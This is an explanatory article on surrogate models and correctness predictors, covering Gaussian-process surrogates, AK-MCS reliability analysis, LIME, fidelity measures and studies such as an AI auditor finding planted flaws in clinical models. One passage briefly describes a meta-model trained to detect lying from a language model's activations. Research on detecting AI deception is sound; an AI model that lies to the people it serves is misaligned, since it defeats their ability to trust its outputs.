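# Surrogate models and meta-models for predicting whether a complex system's outputs are correct

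## What surrogate models and correctness predictors are

A surrogate model is a simple model that takes little computation to run and returns roughly the same output as a complex system when given the same input. Engineers build surrogates of simulations that take hours to run, and machine-learning researchers build them of neural networks that are too complex to interpret directly. A correctness predictor estimates the probability that the complex system's output is right, so that people can decide which outputs to accept and which to check by hand. Both are often called "meta-models", and both learn from records of what the system did, though they need different data.

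### Predicting an output and predicting whether it is right

The complex system, or base system, is a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *y* = *f*(*x*). For example, a program that reads chest X-rays takes an image as input and outputs either "pneumonia" or "clear". Each image also has a true answer, *t*(*x*), which is whether the patient has pneumonia. The program has no access to *t*(*x*) when it reads a new image.

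A surrogate model *g* is a function fitted so that *g*(*x*) is close to *f*(*x*). Its fidelity measures how close they are. For yes-or-no outputs, fidelity is the share of inputs on which *g* and *f* agree. Neither definition involves the truth *t*(*x*). A correctness predictor *c* instead predicts the correctness label *z*, which is 1 when *f*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) and 0 otherwise. Its output *c*(*x*) estimates the probability that *z* = 1.

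Suppose the program reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 900 right. A surrogate with perfect fidelity gives the same 1,000 answers, including the 100 mistakes, so comparing the two models can't reveal which answers are wrong. More data of the same sort doesn't help, because the surrogate is trained on pairs of X-rays and program outputs, which don't include the patients' real conditions. If the same outputs had been right for only 500 of the patients, the surrogate would have been identical.

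A correctness predictor provides information about the program's mistakes, but a perfect one would be hard to build. If there are only two possible diagnoses, a perfect predictor would make it possible to read every X-ray correctly, by keeping the program's answer when the predictor gives 1 and switching to the other diagnosis when it gives 0. Anyone who could build such a predictor would have little need for the original program. Real predictors estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and they can often use cruder evidence than a diagnosis requires, such as the program's tendency to fail on blurred films.

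### Where the two ideas come from

Barton (2022), in *Tutorial*, an introduction to the subject for simulation engineers, credits Robert Blanning with the engineering concept and the word "metamodel", in papers of 1974 and 1975, and Jack Kleijnen with popularizing it. The typical base system was a simulated queue or warehouse, and the engineer wanted to know how an output such as mean waiting time responds to the inputs, under far more conditions than it was practical to simulate. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, applied statistical theory to a related case, scientific codes that take a lot of computation and give the same output every time they run on the same input. In all this work, people understood the base system well because they had written it themselves, and they needed a surrogate only because the base system was slow.

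Neural networks posed the opposite problem because they were quick to run but hard to understand. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* fitted decision trees (branching sequences of simple tests that a person can follow) to the answers of trained networks. The paper reported each tree's accuracy, or how often it was correct, separately from its fidelity, or how often it agreed with the network. On 303 heart-disease records, the network was right in 84.5% of test cases and the tree in 81.8%, and the two agreed in 94.1%.

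If each diagnosis is a yes or no, those figures also imply that the tree reproduced about nine in ten of the network's errors. Exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree, which means the two were both wrong in 13.9% of cases, out of the 15.5% in which the network was wrong. A surrogate's accuracy can also be higher than its fidelity. On a task of recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the tree was correct in 87.6% of cases but agreed with the network in only 85.7%.

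Correctness prediction grew out of the more practical worry that classifiers give answers even when they lack good grounds for them. In *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018) trained a "meta-model" to observe an image classifier, their "base model", and predict whether each of its answers was right. They had in mind cases like medical diagnosis, where a doubtful answer should go to a doctor.

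Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, made this into a general proposal for evaluating AI. They objected that tests usually end in an aggregate score. An X-ray program with 90% accuracy might be right about 97% of adults and 60% of infants, and a doctor reading an infant's X-ray needs the second number. They proposed keeping the individual test results and training a model on them, which they called an assessor and wrote as R̂(*r* | π, μ). The assessor estimates how likely each result *r* is, given a profile π of the AI system and a description μ of the problem it faces. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that when *r* can only be right or wrong, the assessor's output is a probability of correctness. When *r* is a score on a continuous scale, the assessor predicts the score. Because π is an input, one assessor can cover many systems.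 Hernández-Orallo and his coauthors wanted every deployed AI system to come with its own assessor, but their paper was short and appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas, and the serious tests came later.

### The vocabulary

"Metamodel" and "meta-model" have at least five current meanings, so a search for either returns papers that have almost nothing to do with each other. The table applies each meaning to the X-ray program.

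| Field | Usual term | What it would be for the X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and statistics | metamodel, emulator, response surface model | A fast formula that reproduces the program's diagnoses (a surrogate model) |
| Software design | metamodel | A schema: the rules for what a valid patient record may contain |
| Machine learning, on confidence and errors | meta-model | A model that estimates whether a diagnosis is right (a correctness predictor) |
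| Machine learning, on interpretability | meta-model | A network that reads the program's internal activity and answers questions about it |
| Machine learning, on training | meta-model | A forecast of how well the program would do if its makers trained it differently |

The interpretability sense is the easiest to confuse with correctness prediction. *Meta-Models* (Costarelli, Allen and Field, 2024) fed the activations of one language model (the numbers passing between its layers) into a second language model, along with a yes-or-no question about the first model's behavior. The second model was trained on subjects such as sentiment and then tested on whether it could detect lying. Its accuracy was about 0.75 after training on sentiment alone, but adding data on emotions and language identification lowered this to about 0.5, no better than chance. Even a perfect lie detector would not be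 a correctness predictor, because a system can give a wrong answer without lying. Related work, including *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), models the activations themselves as data.

The training sense is recent. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses records of past training runs to forecast a new run's loss, the error measure that training is meant to reduce, before the run starts.

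Correctness predictors also differ in their inputs. An assessor is given the X-ray but not the program's diagnosis, so it can make its prediction before the program runs. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses the word this way and defines an assessor as "an external meta-model", which links the two terms. An answer checker is given both the X-ray and the diagnosis. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), which has "correctness predictors" in its subtitle, calls these two settings "answerless" and "answerful", and calls the base system the "target model". A probe is a small classifier that reads the base system's activations. Chen and colleagues put a probe at each of many layers of their image classifier and trained their meta-model on the probes' outputs.

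### When an exact check exists, and when it doesn't

Some outputs need no predictor because a quick procedure can settle whether they are right. If a program reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97, multiplying the two numbers shows whether it is correct. Formal mathematical proofs can also be checked directly. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a computer verifies each step. The checker doesn't need to learn from examples of good and bad proofs, and it applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof or how unusual the argument is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to estimate the chance that the proof is valid.

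Nothing like this exists for the X-ray program, because no calculation on the image can certify that a lung is clear. Checking a reading requires a second radiologist's opinion, a more detailed scan, or waiting to see how the patient does, and a hospital can do that only for some films. Suppose the program reads 1,000 films a day and makes 100 mistakes, and the staff have time to recheck 100 films. If they pick films at random, they will catch about ten of the mistakes. A correctness predictor is worth having if the 100 films it scores lowest include many more than ten mistakes.

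People usually turn to a learned predictor when there are too many outputs to check, or checking each one is too hard, and no exact test is available. A predictor can also be useful alongside a partial check, such as running software on a set of test cases. A failed test proves that something is wrong, but a pass doesn't show that the software handles untested inputs correctly. When a full check is available and practical, a learned probability is a poor substitute for it.

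### Correctness labels

A correctness predictor learns from examples, each of which needs a correctness label, a record from a trusted source of whether a given output was right or wrong. To create these labels, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026), in *MetaErr*, run an image classifier on pictures whose true class they know and record 1 if the classifier's answer matches and 0 if it does not. For a system that outputs a number, they suggest recording the size of the error instead, and for one that outlines objects in an image, how much its outline overlaps with the true one.

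The trusted source makes mistakes too, and even a low error rate can make many of the "wrong" labels incorrect. Suppose the X-ray program is right about 90% of films, and the radiologists who supply the reference diagnoses are wrong about 5%, independently of the program. Then 14% of the films will be labeled "wrong". This includes 9.5% where only the program erred and 4.5% where only the radiologists did, so the program was actually right about nearly a third of the films labeled "wrong". That share grows as the base system improves, because its real errors become rarer while the radiologists' errors stay as common.

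Correctness labels also apply only to one version of the base system. After the developers retrain the X-ray program, it will fail on different films, so they cannot reuse the old labels. They can compute new ones by running the new version on the old films, because the reference diagnoses remain valid.

### Training data, test data and distribution shift

Training data are the cases a model learns from, and test data are cases its developers hold back to measure how well it learned. Without this separation, a model that had only memorized its examples would score very well. Correctness prediction involves two models that learn, so the data must be divided more carefully. The base system does unusually well on its own training cases, so a predictor trained on those cases would have few errors to learn from and would overestimate how often the system is correct.

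Chen and colleagues therefore divided a standard collection of 50,000 training images into 30,000 for the base model, 10,000 for the meta-model and 10,000 for tuning, and kept the collection's 10,000 test images for the final measurement. Training on fewer images lowered the base model's accuracy to 90.4%, from the 92.5% reported for the same design trained on all 50,000. Totakura and Chakraborty likewise train their meta-model on held-out cases, which they call a "probe set", although it involves no probe in the sense above. The title *Training on the Test Set* refers to the same arrangement, in which the base system's test results become the assessor's training data and the assessor must then be tested on new cases.

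A good test result applies to cases like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it meets in use, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts sending the program films of children. *Learning from learning machines* (Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. A random forest, which predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar training cases, learns to estimate the area of a rectangle from its two sides. If no side in the training data is longer than 10, no training area exceeds 100, so no prediction can either. A 20 by 30 rectangle has an area of 600, so the forest's estimate is at least 500 too low.

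They hope for surrogates that would recover the rule that area equals side times side, and so give correct answers where the forest doesn't. This is an attractive aim for science, but it differs from fidelity to the forest. A surrogate that correctly returns 600 where the forest returns 100 or less models rectangles well but doesn't reproduce the forest's behavior on those inputs.

The loss of accuracy is usually less severe. Li and Liu tested their forecasts on AI models larger than any in the records they had supplied. In all four of their collections of training runs, the average error in predicting the final loss was higher for these larger models than for models of sizes covered by the records. It ranged from about 17% higher to 3.6 times as high.

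When the inputs shift, a correctness predictor is harder to update than a surrogate. To update a surrogate, its developers can run the base system on the new inputs and record its outputs. To update a correctness predictor, they also need the correct answers for those inputs, which may take weeks to arrive. Meanwhile, the base system may be getting worse. If the X-ray program's accuracy drops from 90% to 70% on films from the new scanner, a predictor trained on the old films may still give scores that average 0.9.

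Chen and colleagues tried a version of this by mixing their test images with pictures of objects from none of the ten classes the base model was trained to recognize, so its answer to every added picture was wrong. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For their best predictor, trained on clean data, AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. That is encouraging, but pictures of unfamiliar objects are an extreme shift and may be easy to notice. By contrast, films from a new scanner still show lungs, and the program will still read most of them correctly.

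## Approximating a system's outputs

A surrogate model normally can't show which of a system's outputs are correct. The one common exception is when an output counts as correct as long as it stays within a known limit.

### Building a surrogate

Suppose a simulation takes two hours to compute how far a bridge deck sags under a given traffic load, wind speed and temperature, and engineers want the sag for a million combinations of the three. Running them all would take 228 years. The engineers could instead run 100 combinations in about eight days, fit a simple model to the results, and use that model to estimate the rest.

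Someone building a surrogate model from 100 runs of a system first has to choose which 100 combinations of inputs to run. A grid with ten values of each input needs 1,000 runs for three inputs and a million for six. Picking points at random avoids this growth in the number of runs but leaves clusters and gaps. Latin hypercube sampling, a common compromise, divides the range of each input into 100 slices and places the 100 points so that every slice of every input contains exactly one.

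After running the simulation at these points, the engineers fit the surrogate and compare its predictions with other runs they held back. If the errors are too large, they run the simulation again where the surrogate is least certain, refit, and repeat. Semenova (2025), in *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI*, considers this adaptive sampling especially powerful, but reviewed 20 recent studies and found that they often used basic or improvised designs instead.

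The held-back runs should reflect the loads and weather that the bridge will experience. The test can't include runs that the engineers added during fitting. The acceptable error depends on the purpose, and Semenova argues that performance on the final task often matters more than average error. An engineer checking safety needs to know which side of a limit the sag falls on, and can tolerate an error of several centimeters when the predicted sag is a meter from the limit.

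### What each kind of model assumes

Many different curves pass through the same 100 points, so a surrogate's predictions between them depend on the kind of model the engineers chose.

| Model | What it assumes | What it does where it has no data |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | One formula, such as a quadratic, holds over the whole range | Follows the formula, often to extreme values |
| Gaussian process | Similar inputs give similar outputs, to a degree that a chosen function sets | Returns to a default value and reports high uncertainty |
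| Decision tree | The output is constant within boxes, whose edges are cuts on single inputs | Stays at the value of the outermost box |
| Neural network | Little beyond what its architecture builds in | Hard to predict |

A quadratic in three inputs has ten coefficients, so 100 runs are plenty. In 25 inputs it has 351, and 100 runs can't determine them all. One odd region also distorts a polynomial's fit elsewhere. If a cable goes slack above a certain load and the deck suddenly sags faster, the best-fitting quadratic will be a little wrong everywhere. A Gaussian process rounds off the kink, but most of the resulting error stays at nearby loads. A tree approximates the whole curve with a series of steps.

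Gaussian processes often do best when runs are scarce, but the standard calculation takes about eight times as long when the number of runs doubles. Neural networks handle large datasets and many inputs better. A single decision tree or ordinary neural network gives no estimate of its own error, so engineers often train several and measure how much their predictions differ.

### A Gaussian process, worked through

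A Gaussian process starts from a prior mean *m*, which is the output to expect before any runs, and a kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′), which sets how closely the outputs at two inputs vary together. After some runs, its prediction at a new input *x* is a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

*μ*(*x*) = *m* + **k**(*x*)ᵀ **K**⁻¹ (**y** − *m*)

*σ*²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**(*x*)ᵀ **K**⁻¹ **k**(*x*)

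Here **y** lists the outputs of the runs, **K** is a table of kernel values for every pair of runs, and **k**(*x*) lists the kernel values between *x* and each run. The first formula starts at the prior mean and moves toward the outputs of nearby runs. The second starts at the prior variance and subtracts the uncertainty that those runs remove. Both formulas assume that repeating a run gives the same output. If it doesn't, engineers add the noise variance to the diagonal of **K**.

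Suppose the bridge engineers vary only the load, and measure load and sag as departures from their usual values in convenient units. They set the prior mean to 0, the prior variance to 1 and the kernel to exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the difference between two loads. They have made one run, at load *x* = 0, and the sag was 2.

To predict the sag at *x* = 1, the engineers need the kernel value at distance 1, which is exp(−0.5) = 0.607. With a single run, **K** is the number 1. The predicted mean is therefore 0.607 × 2 = 1.21 and the variance is 1 − 0.607² = 0.63, so the standard deviation is 0.80. At *x* = 0 the mean is 2 and the variance is 0, because they already have the answer there. At *x* = 3 the run has almost no influence, so the mean is 0.02 and the variance is nearly 1.

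The variance depends on where the runs are, not on what they returned. A second run at *x* = 2 would reduce the variance at *x* = 1 from 0.63 to 0.35 whatever sag it returned. The engineers can therefore calculate, before doing a run, how much it would reduce the uncertainty.

### When "correct" means within a limit

Now suppose that any sag above 3 counts as a failure. At *x* = 1, the limit is (3 − 1.21)/0.80 = 2.25 standard deviations above the predicted mean, and a normal distribution has about 1.2% of its probability beyond that point. The surrogate therefore gives a 98.8% probability that the output is acceptable. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and *L* for the limit, the general formula is

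*c*(*x*) = Φ((*L* − *μ*(*x*))/*σ*(*x*)).

This is a correctness predictor that the engineers built without outside labels, since they can label any run by comparing its output with the limit of 3. The X-ray program has no such limit, so a predictor for it has to learn from labeled cases.

Even for the bridge, the 1.2% describes the simulation. If the simulation leaves out corrosion, so does the surrogate. The figure also depends heavily on the prior. If the engineers had set the prior variance to 4, the predicted mean at *x* = 1 would still be 1.21, but the failure probability would be about 13%. One run isn't enough to tell which setting is better. With more runs, engineers usually choose the settings that fit the data best, but the probabilities near the limit still depend on that choice.

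### Finding the limit with few runs

Failures of real structures are rare, so estimating their probability by random sampling takes many runs. If one set of conditions in 1,000 causes a failure, 100,000 random runs will produce about 100 failures, and an estimate from that many failures is still typically off by about 10%. But engineers who want only the failure probability just need to know which side of the limit each input falls on, so they don't need an accurate output everywhere.

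Echard and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2011, called AK-MCS, for active-learning Kriging with Monte Carlo simulation (Kriging is an older name for Gaussian process prediction). *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021), a survey, calls it a cornerstone of many later methods, each of which changes one part or another. It works as follows:

1. Draw a large population of inputs at random from the conditions that the structure will meet.
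2. Run the simulation on a few of them and fit a Gaussian process.
3. For every input in the population, compute *U* = |*μ*|/*σ*, where *μ* is now the predicted distance from the limit. The probability that the surrogate puts this input on the wrong side is Φ(−*U*).
4. Run the simulation on the input with the lowest *U*, and refit.
5. Repeat until few inputs are likely to be on the wrong side, then report the share of the population that the surrogate places beyond the limit.

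In the bridge example, *U* is 2.25 at *x* = 1 and 2.98 at *x* = 3. Its lowest value is 2.24, near *x* = 0.9, so the method would run the simulation there next. The predicted sag is higher at smaller loads and the uncertainty is greater at larger ones, but the combination of the two makes a mistake most likely near *x* = 0.9. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (2017) explains that such targeting helps because a Gaussian process is most accurate close to its existing runs, which may be far from the limit.

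*Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (Yeh, 2026) tested AK-MCS and several variants on problems with 2 to 100 input variables. Each population had at least a million points, but the budget was about 120 runs of the simulated structure for two variables and 1,100 for 100 variables. The method stopped early if the expected number of misclassified points stayed at or below 2% of the predicted number of failures for two rounds in a row.

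That stopping rule depends on the surrogate's estimate of its own errors, which is a weakness when a structure can fail in several unrelated ways. If the surrogate classifies a whole region as safe with little estimated uncertainty, *U* is high throughout the region and the method does not prioritize running the simulation there. Yeh counted a type of failure as "unlearned" if the estimate of its probability was off by more than a factor of two. One variant picked each new input with a gradient-based search of the whole input space, and on three problems with several types of failure it left at least one type unlearned in 59 of 60 attempts. AK-MCS, which picks from the population, did better. On a similar problem with 100 inputs, it left no type unlearned in any of 20 attempts, while the gradient search left at least one unlearned in 14 of 20.

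Across all the methods, 198 attempts left a type of failure unlearned, and all of them underestimated the total failure probability. Most ran out of budget, so the engineer would know that something was unresolved. But 17 met the stopping rule with estimates that were only 38% to 89% of the true value. Thirteen of these 17 had picked their inputs from a population, so that precaution doesn't remove the problem. Yeh recommends checking separately that the runs have covered the different types of failure.

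Another response is to rely less on the Gaussian process's own uncertainty estimates. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) adds conformal prediction, which sets error margins from the model's errors on runs left out of fitting. The resulting guarantees don't require the outputs to follow a normal distribution. But there are no errors to measure in regions where nobody has run the simulation, so better margins don't remove the need to check which regions the runs cover.

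### Surrogates of neural networks

Craven and Shavlik fitted decision trees to neural networks using an algorithm called TREPAN, which addressed a shortage of data. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm divides the records at every split, so each branch soon has few left. With 303 heart-disease records, five successive even splits leave about nine in each branch.

TREPAN avoids this problem by using the network to label new data. At each branching, it generates records that satisfy all the tests higher up the tree, runs the network on them, and picks the test that best separates the network's outputs. A test can be a single condition or a rule such as "at least two of these three symptoms". TREPAN first expands the branch with the highest priority, which is the share of inputs that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those inputs on which the tree and network disagree. A branch that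 1% of inputs reach therefore has a priority of at most 0.01, so rare cases are likely to go unexplained if the user limits the tree's size to keep it readable.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains one output of a network at a time. It makes many small changes to the input, such as deleting words from a text, and records how the output changes. It then fits a linear formula to these results, giving more weight to the inputs closest to the original. The coefficients indicate which parts of the input mattered for that output.

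A local formula can be accurate near one input and useless elsewhere. If the system computes *x*², the best straight line close to *x* = 3 is about 6*x* − 9. At *x* = 3.1 the line gives 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61, but at *x* = 0 it gives −9 instead of 0. The explanation also depends on how much LIME varies the inputs. Suppose a system's output jumps when a patient's age passes 70. For a 68-year-old, LIME will show no effect of age if it varies the age by one year, but a large effect if it varies it by five. Vidal and Ferry (2026) warn in their survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, that explanations added after training, including surrogate models, can be "misleading, unstable, or manipulable".

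### Fidelity and what it hides

Fidelity for yes-or-no outputs is simply the rate of agreement. For numerical outputs, a common measure is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² / Σ(*f*(*x*) − *f̄*)²,

where *f* is the system, *g* is the surrogate and *f̄* is the system's average output. *R*² is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every output and 0 if it does no better than always giving the average.

Both measures are averages, so they barely change when a surrogate misses a rule that affects few inputs. Suppose a fault makes the X-ray program reverse its diagnosis for every patient with a pacemaker, and 1% of patients have one. A surrogate that copies everything except this fault has a fidelity of 99%, the same as one that disagrees with the program on a random 1% of patients, even though the first mispredicts the program's output for every patient with a pacemaker. The same happens with numerical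 outputs. If the outputs have a variance of 1 and a rule adds 1 to 1% of them, a surrogate that misses only this rule has an average squared error of 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 and an *R*² of about 0.99.

Adding test cases of the same kind only makes the 99% estimate more precise. With few test cases, the rule may not show up, since a random sample of 100 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody with a pacemaker. Scoring patients with pacemakers separately would expose the fault, but someone would have to think of doing so. For the same reason, high average accuracy is misleading when the outputs people use aren't selected at random.

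Proving that two models are equivalent means showing that they agree on every input. For models with 25 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can try all 34 million combinations. With 100 such inputs there are more than 10³⁰ combinations, and no fast general method is known. Given any list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables, one can easily build a neural network that outputs 1 when all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If no assignment of the variables meets all the conditions, this network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0; otherwise it is not. A fast test for equivalence would therefore also quickly decide whether any such list can be satisfied, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Computer scientists know of no fast method for solving NP-complete problems, and most doubt that one exists.

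Some cases can still be solved even when a problem is hard in general. Vidal and Ferry point out that solvers for one large class of such problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s because of better algorithms and hardware. For large networks, though, developers mostly rely on samples. If a surrogate and a system agree on all of 3,000 random inputs, their disagreement rate on inputs from the same source is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That bound is useful, but the two could still differ on a rule that affects one patient in 2,000.

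### An audit with planted flaws

Someone who can query the base system can construct rare cases instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well an AI auditor could use this ability. They trained eight models on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to predict either death or "death or dependency" after six months. The models were logistic regressions, explainable boosting machines (which add up a separate curve for each input and some pairs of inputs), gradient-boosted trees and neural networks.

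Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model, bringing the total to 32. One copy underestimated the risk of a subgroup, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could invent patients and get the model's predictions for them, but it couldn't see the model's internals. Its instructions didn't mention planted flaws. Each audit had to produce a surrogate formula and a list of problems, which a program judged by rules Liu and Yang fixed in advance.

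The predictions were in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence. On this scale, GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a mean *R*² of 0.976, against 0.959 for a formula that Liu and Yang fitted by a standard method. Neural networks were the hardest to reproduce, at 0.941. Astra's surrogates were also long, with a median of 128 terms against 42 in the standard formula, so a computer can test them but a doctor could hardly understand one. Given one patient who later had the bad outcome and one who didn't, the clean models themselves assigned the higher risk to the first only about 79% of the time.

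The audits found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. One flaw reversed the effect of being unconscious, which altered the predictions for only 1% of patients, but by an average of 3.85 in log-odds, enough to turn a predicted risk of 90% into 16%. Averaged over all patients, the change was about 0.04, much less than the average difference of 0.126 between GPT-6 Astra's surrogates and the models. The flaw could easily have gone unnoticed in a fidelity score, but all three audits found it. An auditor who invents the patients can make half of them unconscious, so it doesn't matter how rare the condition is in real life. The one flaw that all three audits missed altered the predictions for 18% of patients, but it was the smallest of the reversals.

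These results are for large flaws of three kinds, and the prompt listed all three among the problems to report. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these flaws found all 24. The results don't show whether an AI auditor would find a type of flaw that nobody had described to it, which matters more for general use.

The audits also produced many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these failures described something real but below the program's threshold, typically a small step in a tree-based model. But 15% of the 1,089 described something that the program couldn't find in the model. The audits listed an average of 17.3 problems for clean models and 10.0 for flawed ones. When an audit found a planted flaw, the flaw was at the top of the list in all but one case. But most audits of clean models also had something at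 the top of the list, so a user would still need to check each report against the model.

GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 relationships in the clean models that doctors wouldn't expect. Only 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. Models learn noise along with real patterns, so an accurate description of a model includes both.

### Using an open language model to study a closed one

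Researchers often study language models whose internals are public and hope that the findings apply to commercial models they can't inspect. The open model then serves as a surrogate, although it wasn't trained to imitate the commercial one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this approach with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage.

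One study recorded each model's log-odds of answering yes to every question, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed, which shows how much the answer depended on that sentence. For each pair of models, the study computed the squared correlation, *r*², which is 1 when one model's numbers predict the other's perfectly and 0 when they don't help at all. The median *r*² was 0.72 for the answers, 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words. Random variation doesn't explain the gap between the answers and the sentence effects, because repeated measurements agreed at 0.91 or better.

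The strong correlation between models' log-odds came largely from the models being right about the same questions, and had less to do with how confident they were in each. Two models that mostly answer correctly will both have high log-odds when the true answer is yes and low log-odds when it is no, and this alone produces a strong correlation. Chlenski and colleagues also looked only at questions that both models answered correctly, separating the yes answers from the no answers. Agreement on log-odds was then about 0.2, lower than agreement on the effects of deletions, which was above 0.5. This reversal of the earlier order complicates the reading that models agree on answers and disagree on reasons.

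Researchers are attracted to open models because they can measure internal quantities such as attention weights, which govern how much a model draws on each word as it processes the others. These weights were very similar across the open models, with a median *r*² of 0.90, but one model's weights predicted almost nothing about which deletions changed another model's answer, with a median *r*² of 0.002.

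Open models were still useful in some cases. On the third of questions where Qwen 2.5-14B's own answer depended strongly on one sentence, that sentence was also the most important one for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question and 29% for chance. On the other two-thirds, Qwen picked GPT-4o's most important sentence only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions where Qwen was a good guide to GPT-4o.

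The method also needs the closed model's log-probabilities, which the providers of Claude and the GPT-5 family don't release. Chlenski and colleagues therefore had to leave those models out, and only the providers can run this check on them.

### A surrogate for a population of agents

Approximating a system is harder when the surrogate's outputs affect its later inputs. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 17 language-model agents on a circle. At each step, every agent received a text describing the others' positions relative to its own, and chose to move forward, move back or stay. A run of 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to the language model. The researchers tried to replace these calls with surrogates that predict the probability of each choice from numbers describing the other agents' positions.

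The researchers fitted a separate surrogate for each of three ways of writing the text: a short list of summary statistics and two versions of a histogram. All three did well on artificial arrangements of agents held out of training. But the arrangements in a real run can look quite different, so before letting a surrogate run on its own, the researchers checked whether its training data covered similar ones.

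Both histogram surrogates failed this check. For one, none of the 36 test arrangements had adequate support in the training data. For the other, only 5.3% of 1,430 did, and for most of the rest, the language model's responses to the closest training examples were inconsistent with one another. The researchers abandoned both surrogates without running them.

The summary-statistics surrogate had a narrower fault, which was to overestimate how often the language model, GPT-5.4 mini, would stay put in some arrangements. The language model mostly stayed when the other agents formed two equal groups on opposite sides of the circle, and the surrogate predicted this correctly. But the language model moved when the split was as slight as 52 to 48. For arrangements from real runs in which the language model never stayed, the surrogate gave staying a probability of roughly 4% to 24%. The surrogate based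 its predictions on similar training examples, so it probably applied the behavior at exact balance to arrangements that only resembled it.

The earlier test scores had not revealed this. The average probability of wrongly staying was 13% over 30 arrangements from real runs, and at that rate a full run would contain more than 200 mistaken pauses. Each pause would change the positions that the other agents respond to at the next step, so the surrogate's run could drift from the real one even if most of its predictions were good.

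The researchers revised the surrogate so that one predictor handles almost perfectly balanced arrangements and another handles everything else. They then let the old and new versions run on their own and compared both with 44 new runs of the language model. The revision reduced the average error in the share of agents moving by 0.057. It reduced the error by only 0.013 for how closely the agents ended up together, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and it didn't improve every outcome. The comparison took 55,600 calls to the language model, about as many as 33 full runs with 17 agents.

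## Training and scoring a correctness predictor

A correctness predictor is usually an ordinary classifier, and standard software can fit a small one in minutes. It is harder to get labels that accurately record whether the system's outputs were correct, and to tell from the test results whether the predictor is useful.

### The procedure

Suppose a hospital wants a correctness predictor for its X-ray program. Its engineers would do the following:

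1. Freeze the program, so that every label describes the version in use.
2. Gather films that played no part in the program's training. Divide them into three sets, for fitting, recalibration and testing, and keep all the films of any one patient in the same set.
3. Run the program on every film. Record *z* = 1 if its diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis and *z* = 0 if it doesn't.
4. Fit a classifier *c* that predicts *z* on the first set. Its inputs can include the film, the diagnosis, the program's stated confidence and its internal activations.
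5. Adjust the scores on the second set, so that about 80% of diagnoses scored 0.8 are right.
6. Measure the results on the third set.

Step 4 usually minimizes log loss, the average of −[*z* ln *c* + (1 − *z*) ln(1 − *c*)]. A score of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 if the diagnosis is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. If the program is right about a certain kind of film with probability *p*, the expected loss from giving those films the score *c* is −*p* ln *c* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *c*), which is lowest at *c* = *p*. With enough data, minimizing log loss therefore moves the scores toward the true probabilities.

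A correctness predictor can be as simple as a logistic regression on two inputs. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses the margin, which is how far the X-ray classifier's output lies from its cutoff, and how much that output varies across altered copies of the same X-ray. The study fitted the predictor on 3,080 patients, then tested it on 3,081 others and on patients from outside hospitals.

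At the other extreme, *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (Han and Zhang, 2025) trains a full neural network, the "mentor", to predict the errors of a frozen image classifier, the "mentee". The mentor sees only the image. One part imitates the mentee's class probabilities, and another predicts whether the mentee will be right. The training loss is α*L*ᵣ + (1 − α)*L*_d, where *L*ᵣ is the log loss on correctness and *L*_d measures how badly the mentor imitates the mentee. On the simplest dataset, α rises in equal steps from 1/30 to 1 over 30 passes through the data, so the mentor is trained mostly as a surrogate model at first and only as a correctness predictor by the end.

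Step 2 excludes the program's training films because a neural network can memorize much of what it trained on. Suppose the program is right about 99.9% of its 30,000 training films and 90% of new ones. The training films would supply 30 errors, while 10,000 new films would supply 1,000. Those 30 would also be unusual, since a film that the program failed to memorize may well have the wrong diagnosis on record. The program's confidence would be close to 1 on nearly all the training films, so a predictor trained on them would learn almost nothing about how often the program is right when its confidence on a new film is 0.8.

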